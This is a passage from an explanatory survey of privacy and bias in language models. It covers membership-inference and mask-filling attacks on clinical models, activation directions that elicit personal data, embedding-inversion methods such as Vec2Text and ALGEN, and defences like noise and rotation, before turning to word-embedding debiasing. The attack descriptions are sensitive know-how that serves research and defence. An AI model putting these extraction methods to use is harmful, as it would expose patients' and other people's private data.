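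*TRAP* (2026) builds such a comparison into its measure. It trains two models in the same way on different halves of the data, then subtracts one model's log-probability for a sensitive string from the other's. Both models would give "gravis" a similarly high probability after "myasthenia", so the difference is near zero. If the model trained on Parnell's note gives her record number a probability of one in ten, and the other gives it one in a million, the difference is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. Training can also penalise this difference, which reduced the worst leakage with little loss of usefulness on student essays, invented job applications and clinical case reports.

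Tests that only use prompts may miss some leakage. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (Marchyok, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed vectors that make a model generate more personal details when added to its internal activations. The method doesn't need the training data, and it extracted substantially more personal details than prompt-based attacks. It does need access to the model's internals, which anyone has once a hospital releases the model for download.

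### Filling in the masks with the model's help

Scrubbing protects people much less if the owner publishes a scrubbed collection but trains the model on the original text. *R.R.* ("Recollect and Rank"; Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows how an attacker can combine the scrubbed text with access to the model. The attacker gives the model a scrubbed passage, asks it to repeat the passage with the gaps filled, and collects the names, dates and places it produces over many attempts. The attacker then puts each candidate into the gap and picks the one that is most probable under the trained model, after adjusting for its probability under the public model the owner built on.

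The attack's first choice was correct for 11% to 33% of the masked details in court cases, Enron emails and synthetic texts, depending on the model and the collection. Earlier attacks reached at most 19%. Places were easier to recover than people's names, partly because large cities are easy to guess without having memorized the text. Meng and colleagues did not test models trained with differential privacy, which might resist the attack.

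If a model is trained only on the scrubbed copy, the removed words are not in its training data, so this attack could recover only what the context suggests or what the software missed. An owner who publishes scrubbed text should therefore train any public model on that version.

### Finding out whether someone was in the data

Masking changes only a small part of most notes. Safe Harbor would remove 7 of the 22 words in the line about Parnell, and the model would train on the other 15 in their original order. Long phrases are usually unique to one document, as Lison and Anderson found in court judgments, so the remaining text can still be distinctive enough for a model to assign it a higher probability than similar text it wasn't trained on.

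Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *De-identification is not always enough*, tested whether a classifier that assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries leaks personal data. They trained it on 8,066 de-identified summaries from MIMIC-III. An attacker who has a patient's note de-identifies it in the same way, submits it to the classifier and passes the returned probabilities to a second classifier, trained to tell training examples from others. This attack reached an AUC of 0.79.

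The attack flagged members of the training data at a rate 47 percentage points higher than it flagged outsiders. For example, it would have this gap if it flagged 70% of members and 23% of outsiders. If one in a hundred of the people checked were in the training data, only about 3% of those flagged would then be members. Sarkar and colleagues also assumed a very strong attacker, whose second classifier learned from the hospital's own model and from records whose membership was already known.

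The researchers then replaced the real notes with synthetic ones. A program extracted key phrases from each real note, and GPT-3.5 wrote a new note containing them in the same order. With 4,033 training notes, the attack's AUC was 0.75 for real notes and between 0.71 and 0.74 for synthetic ones, while the classifier's F1 fell from 0.69 to between 0.66 and 0.68. The small gain in privacy is unsurprising, because each synthetic note closely followed one real patient's note and the method did not use differential privacy.

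Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, got a much weaker result from Llemr, a language model trained on the de-identified MIMIC-IV collection to answer questions about patient records. Its average error was 1.96 on questions and answers from its training data and 2.22 on others, but the two groups overlapped so much that the attack's AUC was 0.54. Paraphrasing the training questions made no real difference. These simple attacks used only the model's error, and stronger ones might do better. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), Carlini and others showed in 2022 that a standard form of membership inference substantially underestimates leakage.

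Researchers disagree about what membership inference attacks show about de-identification. Sarkar and colleagues describe an experiment by Vakili and Dalianis in which the attack worked equally well whether the training notes contained real names or surrogates. Vakili and Dalianis concluded that the attack is a poor measure of what surrogates achieve. Sarkar and colleagues agree but add that surrogates therefore don't protect against it. Both are right, because surrogates hide who a note is about, while membership inference tests whether the whole note was in the training data.

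An attacker who needs Parnell's note to run the attack already knows what it says, so learning that the note was in the training data matters only if it reveals something more. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that it can reveal where someone received care. It can also reveal why the hospital selected the record. A note from Parnell's first visit might mention only double vision, but its presence in the training data of a model for myasthenia gravis patients would still reveal her diagnosis.

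The same paper argues that successful membership inference isn't a privacy risk by itself, especially with de-identified data. It proposes a test that a model passes if no prompt that reveals membership also points to a single person. A model trained on Parnell's note would have trouble passing. Sarkar and colleagues recommend that hospitals avoid publishing models with full access to their prediction probabilities if membership itself would be sensitive.

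### Does de-identified text train a worse model?

De-identification has little effect on model performance in many clinical tasks, because a patient's name doesn't help identify the illness. In a 2019 study of emergency-department notes, Obeid and colleagues trained classifiers to detect altered mental status and found no significant difference in performance between original and de-identified text.

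The de-identification method matters more when a program has to label individual words. In a 2020 study of Swedish clinical notes by Berg, Henriksson and Dalianis, surrogates had little effect on a program that learned to find clinical terms, but deleting every sentence that contained an identifier made its results considerably worse. Detectors that removed many harmless words also made the results worse. In 2022, Vakili and colleagues used de-identified Swedish notes at an earlier stage, to adapt a general BERT model to clinical language. Neither surrogates nor deleted sentences reduced its performance on later tasks, probably because the collection was so large that losing those sentences made little difference.

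*Which anonymization technique is best for which NLP task?* (2022), a systematic comparison on clinical text, answers with "It depends" in its full title.

Replacing identifiers with category tags can make a model worse at handling real names later. *Publicly Available Clinical BERT Embeddings* (2019) introduced ClinicalBERT, trained on MIMIC-III notes in which placeholders had replaced the identifiers. It beat ordinary BERT on three clinical tests but scored lower on two tests of finding identifiers, with 91.5 and 92.6 against BERT's 93.9 and 92.8. The researchers suspected that the placeholders were the cause, because the tests used realistic invented names, and suggested putting such names into the training text.

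*Enhancing Clinical Models with Pseudo Data for De-identification* (2025) compared models trained on masked notes with models trained on notes containing surrogates. When the word before "Pediatrician" was hidden, the model trained on masked notes predicted an asterisk, while the one trained on surrogates predicted the surname "Jones". The paper's best model beat the best earlier one at finding identifiers by 1.5 points of F1. But the models trained on masked notes also beat ClinicalBERT, which was trained on the same collection, so placeholders are probably not the only reason for ClinicalBERT's weak results.

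## Can a text be recovered from its embedding?

An organisation can also expose text by sending the text's embeddings to someone else. The hospital in the earlier example stores embeddings of its notes with an outside search company. When a doctor searches for "weakness and double vision", the hospital embeds those words, the company's vector database finds the closest stored vectors and returns their positions, and the hospital opens the matching notes. The company never receives any text. Chatbots that look up documents before answering often use the same kind of database. Other organisations send embeddings to an outside service that classifies them, for example to sort customers' messages.

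Many people assumed that sharing embeddings instead of text protected privacy. Song and Raghunathan (2020) noted in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* that some systems computed embeddings on the user's device to keep the text private, then shared the vectors. They warned that vectors aren't safe just because people can't read them. An embedding isn't encrypted, and anyone who can run the model that produced it can embed a guess at the text and compare the two vectors.

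### From a list of words to the exact sentence

Song and Raghunathan trained networks to predict which words a sentence contained from its embedding alone. Their attacks on widely used models recovered between 50% and 70% of the words (F1 scores of 0.5 to 0.7), though not their order. For Edith Parnell's note, even an unordered list with "harbour", "pilot" and "myasthenia" would be harmful. Song and Raghunathan also used embeddings from one type of model to identify authors among hundreds of candidates. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author, this worked 1.5 to 3 times as well as earlier methods.

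Three years later, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages word for word. Their method, Vec2Text, looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one. If φ is the embedding model and e the stolen vector, the attacker wants the text x that maximises

cos(φ(x), e)

There are far too many possible texts to try, so the attacker works by guessing and correcting:

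1. A network trained on millions of texts and their embeddings writes a first guess from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker embeds the guess with the same model that produced the stolen vector.
3. A second network receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected version.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the paper's tests.

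One of the paper's examples is a sentence about the German artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and a birth date 20 years off. The second had the right year and profession, the third differed from the original only by a comma, and the fourth was exact.

The method depends on step 2. After 50 rounds, the attack recovered 52.0% of passages exactly when it embedded each guess, and 4.2% when it corrected the text without this feedback. The first guess hardly matters, since the attack did about as well when it started from random words. Keeping several alternative corrections at each round raised exact recovery from 40.6% to 92.0% on short Wikipedia passages.

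| Text | Embedding model | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, 32 tokens | GTR-base (open) | 92.0% |
| Web passages, about 32 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 60.9% |
| Web passages, about 81 tokens | OpenAI's ada-002 | 8.0% |
| Clinical notes, first 32 tokens | GTR-base (open) | 26.0% |

The clinical notes came from MIMIC-III, with invented names replacing the removed ones, and each contained at least one name. Vec2Text was not trained on medical text, but it recovered 89.2% of the full names. It did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic", and it sometimes got a letter or two wrong in a rare surname.

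Longer texts are harder to recover exactly, partly because one wrong token spoils the match. If each token had the same independent chance of being right, the 60.9% at 32 tokens would imply about 28% at 81 tokens. The measured rate was 8.0%, so each token also became harder to recover. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, suggest that this is because an embedding has a fixed size and discards more detail when the text is longer. Most of the words may still be recovered. For the 81-token passages, the overlap between the recovered and original words was 84 out of 100. Morris and colleagues did not test texts beyond 128 tokens, and a whole discharge letter embedded as one vector would be much safer than a single sentence. But search systems often embed documents in short passages, which helps the attacker.

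Later tests support the main findings. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reproduced the key results with the published models and also recovered some passwords from their embeddings, even though passwords carry little meaning. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on newer commercial models. On 800 health-related chatbot requests of 60 to 80 characters, it recovered 47.4% exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% from Mistral's model and 14.8% from GTR-base. For general requests the rates were 24.5%, 18.5% and 11.1%. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one guess at a time, so an attacker who used more rounds or guesses would probably recover more. The health requests, which were not clinical notes, may also have been easy to recover because many share stock phrases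 such as "What are the symptoms of".

### Attacks that need less preparation

Vec2Text requires millions of embeddings from the target model and about two days of training on four graphics processors. Embedding five million short passages with OpenAI's model cost about $35 in 2023, so collecting the embeddings was never a serious obstacle, but an attacker had to repeat both steps for every embedding model. Newer attacks need much less data and training.

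Zhang and colleagues' method, ZSInvert, needs no training for a new embedding model. An ordinary language model proposes likely next words, and the attacker keeps the partial sentences whose embeddings are most similar to the stolen one. The attacker then asks the language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. A small correction model, trained once, combines the attempts. On web passages, the F1 for matching words was between 50 and 60 out of 100 for four embedding models. The openings of Enron emails took about 30 seconds each to reconstruct, and GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked something about the original, a low bar because any information counted. The reconstruction of one email congratulating a colleague was ungrammatical but included the promotion and the new title.

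ALGEN, the method of Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, exploits a few leaked texts whose embeddings the attacker also holds. The attacker trains a text generator on embeddings from a model of their own, then finds the matrix W that best converts the victim's vectors into that model's space:

E_victim × W ≈ E_attacker

This is ordinary least squares, which a computer solves in one step. Chen and colleagues measured success with Rouge-L, which scores from 0 to 100 how much of the original word sequence the recovered text preserves. With 1,000 leaked pairs, ALGEN scored 41.5 on OpenAI's ada-002, while Vec2Text trained on the same number stayed below 20 on the open models tested. With a single pair, ALGEN scored about 10, compared with 7.1 for random vectors. This is weak evidence of a leak, though Chen and colleagues describe the attack as partly successful.

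According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a method called Zero2Text also removes the need for leaked pairs. It has a language model propose sentences, embeds them with the victim's model, and uses the results to improve its conversion between the two spaces as it goes.

All of these attacks need either access to the victim's embedding model or some matching texts. A thief who copies a database may have neither, and may not even know which model produced the vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that not knowing the model offers limited protection. Their method, vec2vec, learns to translate vectors from an unknown model into the space of a known one, using two collections of embeddings made from different texts. It relies on models' tendency to arrange meanings in similar ways. Training aims to make translated vectors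 look like real ones from the known model, to recover the starting vector when it is translated there and back, and to keep texts as close to each other as they were before.

To test their method for translating embeddings between models, Jha and colleagues translated 8,192 vectors at a time and checked whether each landed closest to the true embedding of the same text. Between models with different architectures, this happened 82% to 100% of the time on Wikipedia text, which was similar to the training data. On medical records, it happened 1% to 60% of the time, depending on the pair of models. The translated medical vectors also revealed much less about patients than the true embeddings did. Among the ten disease descriptions closest to each vector, at least one applied to the patient for 9% to 36% of the translated vectors, compared with 76% to 100% of the true embeddings.

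The researchers translated the vectors of 50 Enron emails and then ran an inversion method on the results. With the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that 80% of the reconstructions revealed some information, such as names, dates or a topic. These results fall short of recovering exact text from an unknown model. The attack also needs many stolen vectors. With one pair of models, 50,000 worked nearly as well as a million, but 10,000 were almost useless.

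### Adding noise

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every position of the vector. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base embeddings, using numbers drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.01, search quality fell by about 2%, while Vec2Text's BLEU score, which measures how well short runs of words match, fell to 13% of its original value. At σ = 0.1, search stopped working. For a vector of length 1 with 768 numbers, the noise has a typical length of σ√768, which is 0.28 at σ = 0.01 and 2.8 at σ = 0.1.

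The attacker in this test had trained only on vectors without noise. Zhang and colleagues' attack does not train on the target's vectors, and it did about as well at σ = 0.01 as without noise. Its F1 fell substantially only at σ = 0.1, which also made the vectors useless for search.

An attacker can also remove some of the noise before inverting an embedding. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why Vec2Text struggles even when it trains on noisy vectors. Vec2Text corrects its guess using the difference between the stolen vector and the embedding of the current guess. If the embedding service adds fresh noise each time, that difference contains two lots of noise, with a typical combined length of 0.39 at σ = 0.01. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks and the noise dominates. The paper's attack therefore trains a separate network to clean the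 vectors. Training needs no clean vectors, because a statistical formula can estimate the network's error from noisy ones if the attacker knows the noise level. The attacker can measure that level to within about 1% by submitting one text ten times. The attack raised BLEU by about 154% over Vec2Text trained on noisy vectors, but that baseline performed poorly, so the gain doesn't show that most of the text was recovered.

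If a hospital adds fresh noise each time it rebuilds its index, a thief who collects ten versions can average them to reduce the noise to about a third of its original level.

Noise can also reduce accuracy more than the search results suggest. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's ada-002 vectors on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At σ = 0.05, ALGEN's Rouge-L fell from 38.2 to 20.6, but accuracy also fell, from 74.5% to 49.5%.

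They also tried noise that satisfies a version of differential privacy in which the protection weakens with the distance between vectors. The attack's Rouge-L on the protected vectors was between 10.9 and 13.4, and random vectors scored 12.4, so it recovered essentially nothing. They nevertheless conclude that this defence failed, because the attack kept more than a quarter of its original Rouge-L. At ε = 12, the vectors remained nearly as useful for classification as before. This is the most promising result among these defences, but it is narrow. Vectors that a classifier can use still contain information about the text, and an attack with more training data than ALGEN's 1,000 pairs might extract some of it.

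In an earlier system, *Differentially Private Representation for NLP*, the user's device drops some words at random, embeds the rest and adds noise before sending the vector to a server. Sousa and Kern describe the attacker as an eavesdropper between the device and the server. Dropping words strengthens the privacy guarantee because a dropped word can't affect the output. Suppose that with noise alone, including any one word changes the probability of an output by at most a factor of e^ε, with ε = 1. If the device drops each word half the time, the limit becomes (e + 1)/2, or about 1.86, which corresponds to ε = 0.62.

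The server's model also trains on noisy vectors so that it tolerates them. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* reports no significant loss of accuracy on its classification tasks, and less discrimination between groups in most cases. The system dates from 2020, before Vec2Text, so its tests could not include the attacks above. It also suits classification better than search, since a search for "myasthenia" may fail if the device happened to drop that word.

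### Rounding, rotating and mapping vectors

Rounding the numbers in an embedding harms search quality less than adding noise does. Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits, which allows at most 256 different values. This reduced what Vec2Text could reconstruct and preserved search quality. But they used the published attack models, which had been trained on unrounded vectors. An attacker could train on vectors rounded in the same way, and the result is weak evidence that rounding would protect against that.

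Some owners apply a secret transformation instead. The simplest, which *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes, multiplies every vector by a secret number. This changes a vector's length but not its direction. If the secret number is 7, the toy vector for *nurse*, (1, 2, 2), becomes (7, 14, 14). Dividing either vector by its length gives (1/3, 2/3, 2/3), so the attacker doesn't need the secret.

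A secret rotation is harder to undo. Rotating every vector the same way preserves the distances between them, so search works exactly as before. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) tested this on 500 vectors that a database had marked as deleted but still held in storage. On a scale from 0 to 1, Vec2Text's Rouge-L was 0.073 on the rotated vectors. After the researchers reversed the rotation with the key, it was 0.215, about the same as for vectors that had never been rotated. But a thief who breaks into the server may find the key in its configuration files.

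A thief can also work out the rotation without the key. If the embedding model is public and the vectors have 768 numbers, 768 known texts with independent vectors are enough to solve for the rotation exactly. ALGEN does something similar by estimating a matrix from leaked pairs. Chen and colleagues tested a transformation of the same kind by shuffling the positions of the numbers in every vector, and Rouge-L fell only from 42.9 to 35.3 on one model. *SHARD* (2026) warns against defences that rely only on hiding the orientation of the space.

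Owners can also train a network to map vectors into a different space. *Transform Before You Query* (2025) reports that this reduced Vec2Text's Rouge-L to between 16% and 30% of its original value and lowered search recall by about 1%. Vec2Text does not translate between spaces, so ALGEN and vec2vec, which do, would be a more demanding test of this defence.

Another approach is to train the embedding model to leak less. Song and Raghunathan trained theirs against a simulated attacker, which reduced the success of inversion by 30% and of attribute inference by 80%, with a minor loss of usefulness. Their inversion attacks recovered only unordered words, so it is unclear how well this defense would work against a method that corrects its guesses. The defense also requires control of the embedding model, which a hospital that uses a commercial service doesn't have.

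### Sharing vectors in place of medical notes

Software that finds identifiers in medical notes works better if it learns from the notes of many hospitals, but the hospitals can't pool their notes until someone has removed the identifiers. Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues proposed sharing vectors instead in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019). Each hospital would label the identifiers in its own notes, turn the notes into vectors with a shared program and contribute only the vectors and labels.

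The program produces one vector for each token and adds random noise. It trains against two simulated attackers. One guesses whether a set of protected vectors and a set of ordinary word embeddings come from the same sentence. The other makes the same guess about two sets of protected vectors. To make a false pair, the researchers replace a single identifier with one of its N nearest neighbours among the word embeddings, so the program learns to make an identifier such as "Parnell" indistinguishable from similar words.

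With N = 100, a detector trained on the protected vectors reached an F1 of 97.4% on a standard collection of 1,304 medical documents, compared with 97.67% for one trained on the text. The researchers then froze the program and trained the attackers for another 50 rounds, but the attackers still did no better than chance for N up to 500. At N = 1,000, training became unstable and the attackers succeeded. A simpler training procedure also failed to stop the attackers, which reached more than 80% accuracy after 20 further rounds.

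This was a careful test for 2019, but it doesn't establish the paper's claim that the vectors contain no protected health information. The attackers answered a yes-or-no question about one replaced identifier, and none tried to reconstruct the sentence. They also trained on a small collection, whereas anyone with the shared program could run millions of public sentences through it and train a much larger model to reverse it, as Vec2Text does. The training also doesn't teach the model to hide words that aren't labelled as identifiers, such as "myasthenia gravis". An attacker who recovered those words could use them to search for the patient without knowing the name.

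Giving each token its own vector also reveals more than compressing a whole passage into one. According to *ctELM* (2026), researchers recovered text from BERT's token-level vectors in 2024. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different inputs to a transformer language model almost never produce the same internal vectors, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact input from them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies the same problem when the attacker has only the last layer's vectors, one for each token.

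These results don't transfer directly to Friedrich and colleagues' vectors, which come from a small recurrent network that adds noise and has learned to discard some information. The names may therefore be well hidden. But a modern attack would probably recover most of the surrounding medical text, so a hospital shouldn't rely on the method without testing it against one.

### Treating vectors like the text

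Morris and colleagues recommend giving embeddings the same technical, and perhaps legal, protection as the original text. The evidence supports this for short passages, especially when the attacker can use the same embedding model. Embeddings of long documents or from unknown models leak less, but attacks have improved quickly, and a thief can keep stolen vectors until better attacks exist.

The company storing the vectors for the hospital's search index therefore needs the same contract, access limits and security checks as a company storing the notes. If a patient requests deletion, the vectors must be deleted too. *Ghost Vectors* found that a database may mark a vector as deleted without erasing it, and proposes encrypting stored vectors and destroying the key to delete them. The hospital can also de-identify each note before embedding it. An attacker who inverts the vector can then recover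 at most the de-identified text, which for Parnell would still include the harbour pilot and her illness.

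## How is social bias removed from word embeddings?

An embedding can harm people even if it reveals nothing about them. Suppose a hospital uses word vectors to rank job applications, and the vector for "surgeon" lies closer to men's names than to women's. Two applicants with identical qualifications may then be ranked differently because of their first names. Researchers developed the main debiasing methods for fixed word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe.

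### How word vectors pick up stereotypes

GloVe learns from counts alone. A program goes through a large collection of text and counts how often each word appears near each other word, for example within ten words. It then adjusts the vectors until, for any words i and j,

wᵢ · w̃ⱼ + bᵢ + b̃ⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Here Xᵢⱼ is the count, wᵢ is the vector of word i, w̃ⱼ is a second vector that describes word j as a neighbour, and the b terms adjust for how common each word is. Two words get similar vectors if they tend to appear near the same words. If writers surround "nurse" with words they also use around "she" and "mother", the vector of "nurse" ends up near the vectors of "she" and "mother".

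Counting phrases can suggest the opposite gender bias from the one embeddings show. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because people often leave common assumptions unsaid. Embeddings draw on all of a word's contexts, and they still place "nurse" closer to words for women.

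Some of these associations are accurate. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) compared GloVe vectors with US employment statistics for 50 occupations. The more women worked in an occupation, the closer its word was to female words, with a correlation of 0.90. The same vectors also contain harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, and harmful ones, such as African American names with unpleasant words. An earlier draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (2016), called prejudice a kind of bias "identifiable only by its negative consequences". An algorithm can't identify prejudice on its own, so people have to decide which associations to remove.

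### Analogies

Differences between word vectors often represent relationships. In the word2vec vectors that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which came from Google News articles,

man − woman ≈ king − queen

A program can use arithmetic on word embeddings to complete "man is to king as woman is to…" with "queen". The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to…" with "homemaker".

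To avoid picking such puzzles by hand, the researchers had a program generate pairs of words x and y that differ in roughly the way "she" and "he" do. Its score for a pair is

cos(she − he, x − y)

if x and y are at most 1 apart, and 0 otherwise. All vectors have length 1, so this limit keeps pairs within 60 degrees of each other. Without it, the program would pair most words with "her", because that is such a strongly feminine word. Ten US crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least half of them called 29 pairs stereotyped, including sewing–carpentry and nurse–surgeon, and 72 appropriate, including queen–king and ovarian cancer–prostate cancer.

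Analogies are easy to understand but exaggerate bias, because programs that complete them don't allow the answer to repeat a word from the question. Given "man is to doctor as woman is to…", the program can't return "doctor", even if that is the nearest word, so it has to return a different word for "woman" than for "man".

### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan and colleagues adapted a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words faster when the categories they have to pair seem related to them. Their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) replaces reaction time with cosine similarity. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as male and female terms. For each target word w,

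s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B

A positive s(w) means that the word leans towards A. The effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all target words

Take these invented similarities:

| Word | he | man | she | woman | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| pilot | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
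| librarian | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| nurse | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

With engineer and pilot as X, the averages are 0.2 and −0.2. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.224, so d = 0.4/0.224, or about 1.79. The maximum d is 2, and psychologists usually call a d of 0.8 large.

A permutation test then divides the target words into two equal groups in every possible way to estimate how often the result would occur by chance. Four words can be divided in only six ways, so even this perfect separation would occur by chance one time in six. Several of Caliskan and colleagues' tests use eight words in each group, which allows 12,870 divisions.

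They reproduced every human association that they tested. These are some of the effect sizes:

| Association | People | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European American names with pleasant words, African American with unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Science with male terms, arts with female terms | 1.47 | 1.24 |

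The columns can't be compared directly. The human figures measure variation among people, and the GloVe figures measure variation among words.

WEAT also measures only a difference between two groups of words. If every similarity to "he" and "man" in the example rose by 0.2, "librarian" would lean male and "nurse" only slightly female, but d would still be 1.79. *ML-EAT* (2024) proposes a multilevel version of the test because the standard one returns only an effect size and a p-value.

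### Finding a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, hard debiasing, assumes that most gender information in an embedding lies along one direction. The difference between "woman" and "man" gives a rough estimate of that direction, but "man" can also mean people in general and is also used as an exclamation and a verb. The researchers therefore combined ten word pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

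They combined the pairs with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Subtracting each pair's midpoint removes what its two words share, such as being a parent. Each word then differs from the midpoint by half of the pair's difference vector d, so the analysis looks for the unit vector g that maximises

(g · d₁)² + (g · d₂)² + … + (g · d₁₀)²

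Suppose there are only two pairs, with differences (1.2, 0.1, 0) and (1.2, −0.1, 0). The sum of their squared projections onto g is 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88 for g = (1, 0, 0) and 0.02 for g = (0, 1, 0). The best direction is exactly (1, 0, 0), because the second components, 0.1 and −0.1, cancel out.

In the Google News vectors, the first direction explained far more of the variation than any other. *It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) reproduced the original figure of about 60%, but in the paper's own vectors the first direction explained only a little over 40%, and it took two directions to pass 70%.

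### Neutralising and equalising

The next step is to decide which words should carry no gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, such as "mother" and "waitress". A classifier trained on this list extended it to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases, and they treated the rest as neutral. This step is fragile because the classifier's F1 score was only about 0.63, and any stereotyped word it wrongly labels gender-specific keeps its bias.

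To neutralise a word, the program subtracts its component along g and rescales the rest to length 1:

w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

Let g = (1, 0, 0), with positive numbers on the female side, and let *babysit* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component along g is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6g leaves (0, 0.8, 0), and dividing by the length, 0.8, gives (0, 1, 0).

If *grandmother* = (0.8, 0.6, 0) and *grandfather* = (−0.6, 0.8, 0), neutralising "babysit" changes its similarity to "grandmother" from 0.96 to 0.6 and its similarity to "grandfather" from 0.28 to 0.8. "Babysit" is now closer to "grandfather" because "grandmother" and "grandfather" also differ outside the gender direction, and neutralising "babysit" doesn't remove that difference.

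Equalising fixes this in three steps:

1. Average the pair, which gives (0.1, 0.7, 0), and remove the gender component, which leaves ν = (0, 0.7, 0). Both words get this as their shared part.
2. Centre the gender components. They are 0.8 and −0.6 and their average is 0.1, so they become 0.7 and −0.7, and the program keeps only their signs.
3. Give each word a gender component long enough to bring its total length to 1. That length is √(1 − 0.7²), or about 0.71.

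The results are *grandmother* = (0.71, 0.70, 0) and *grandfather* = (−0.71, 0.70, 0), and the similarity of "babysit" to each is now 0.70. Every neutral word e is equally similar to both words in a pair because it has no gender component, so its similarity to each is e · ν. Hall Maudslay and colleagues supplied this proof because they found the original equations hard to follow.

Centring matters because the two words in a pair can have gender components with the same sign. In the Google News vectors, both "male" and "female" had a positive (female) component, so scaling them without centring would have made them identical.

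Equalising also removes distinctions that some users need. A law can "grandfather" an old building, but nobody "grandmothers" one. For such cases Bolukbasi and colleagues offer soft debiasing, which looks for a matrix T that minimises

|(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW|² + λ |(TN)ᵀ(TB)|²

W holds all the word vectors, N holds the neutral ones, and B is the gender direction. The first term grows when T changes the similarities between words, and the second grows when neutral words keep a gender component. A larger λ puts more weight on removing gender, and when λ is very large the result matches neutralising. The researchers used λ = 0.2.

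### What hard debiasing achieved

After hard debiasing, crowd workers judged 6% of the top 150 she–he pairs stereotyped, down from 19%. "He is to doctor as she is to…" now gave "physician" instead of "nurse". Soft debiasing removed less. Scores on standard tests of word similarity (RG and WS) and analogies hardly moved:

| Test | Original vectors | After hard debiasing | After soft debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
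| RG | 62.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| WS | 54.5 | 54.1 | 54.2 |
| Analogies | 57.0 | 57.0 | 56.8 |

These results show less than they seem to. A drop was almost certain because the program built the pairs from "she" and "he", which had also helped to define the removed direction. The benchmarks contain few words for which gender matters, and removing one direction out of 300 should barely affect the rest.

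Hard debiasing removes some of the gender information it is meant to keep. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested this with 506 analogies that should survive debiasing, such as boy is to girl as nephew is to niece. On vectors trained on Gigaword, a news collection, the error rate rose from 9.3% to 27.1% after the best version of hard debiasing. On Wikipedia vectors, it rose from 8.7% to 18.8%.

Debiasing can also reduce indirect bias, where two neutral words are similar because both lean toward the same gender. Suppose the first number in a vector represents gender. The vectors (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.36, which falls to 0 when the first number is removed, so all of it came from gender. By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, the occupations closest to "softball", as opposed to "football",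 included "infielder" and "major leaguer" instead of "receptionist" and "waitress". This was one example, and later tests found that much of the bias survives.

One objection to debiasing is that the vectors only reflect society, and that some stereotypes are useful statistics. Bolukbasi and colleagues reply that a search engine that ranks John's page above Mary's for "computer science" widens an existing gap, and they recommend erring on the side of neutrality. Their reply is strong when a system ranks people, but weaker for a historian or sociologist who studies the stereotypes themselves, since debiasing would remove the evidence.

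### Confining gender to one number

Removing gender entirely is a problem in medicine, where a patient's sex can matter. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Gender-Neutral Word Embeddings*, present GN-GloVe, which trains new vectors with gender in one reserved position. A user can keep that number or drop it. Training minimises

J = J_G + λ_d J_D + λ_e J_E

J_G is GloVe's usual error in predicting the counts. J_D falls as male words such as "father" and female words such as "mother" move apart in the reserved position. To calculate J_E, the program takes each neutral word's vector without the reserved position, squares its component along the gender direction, and adds up the squares. It recalculates the gender direction at the start of each pass through the data.

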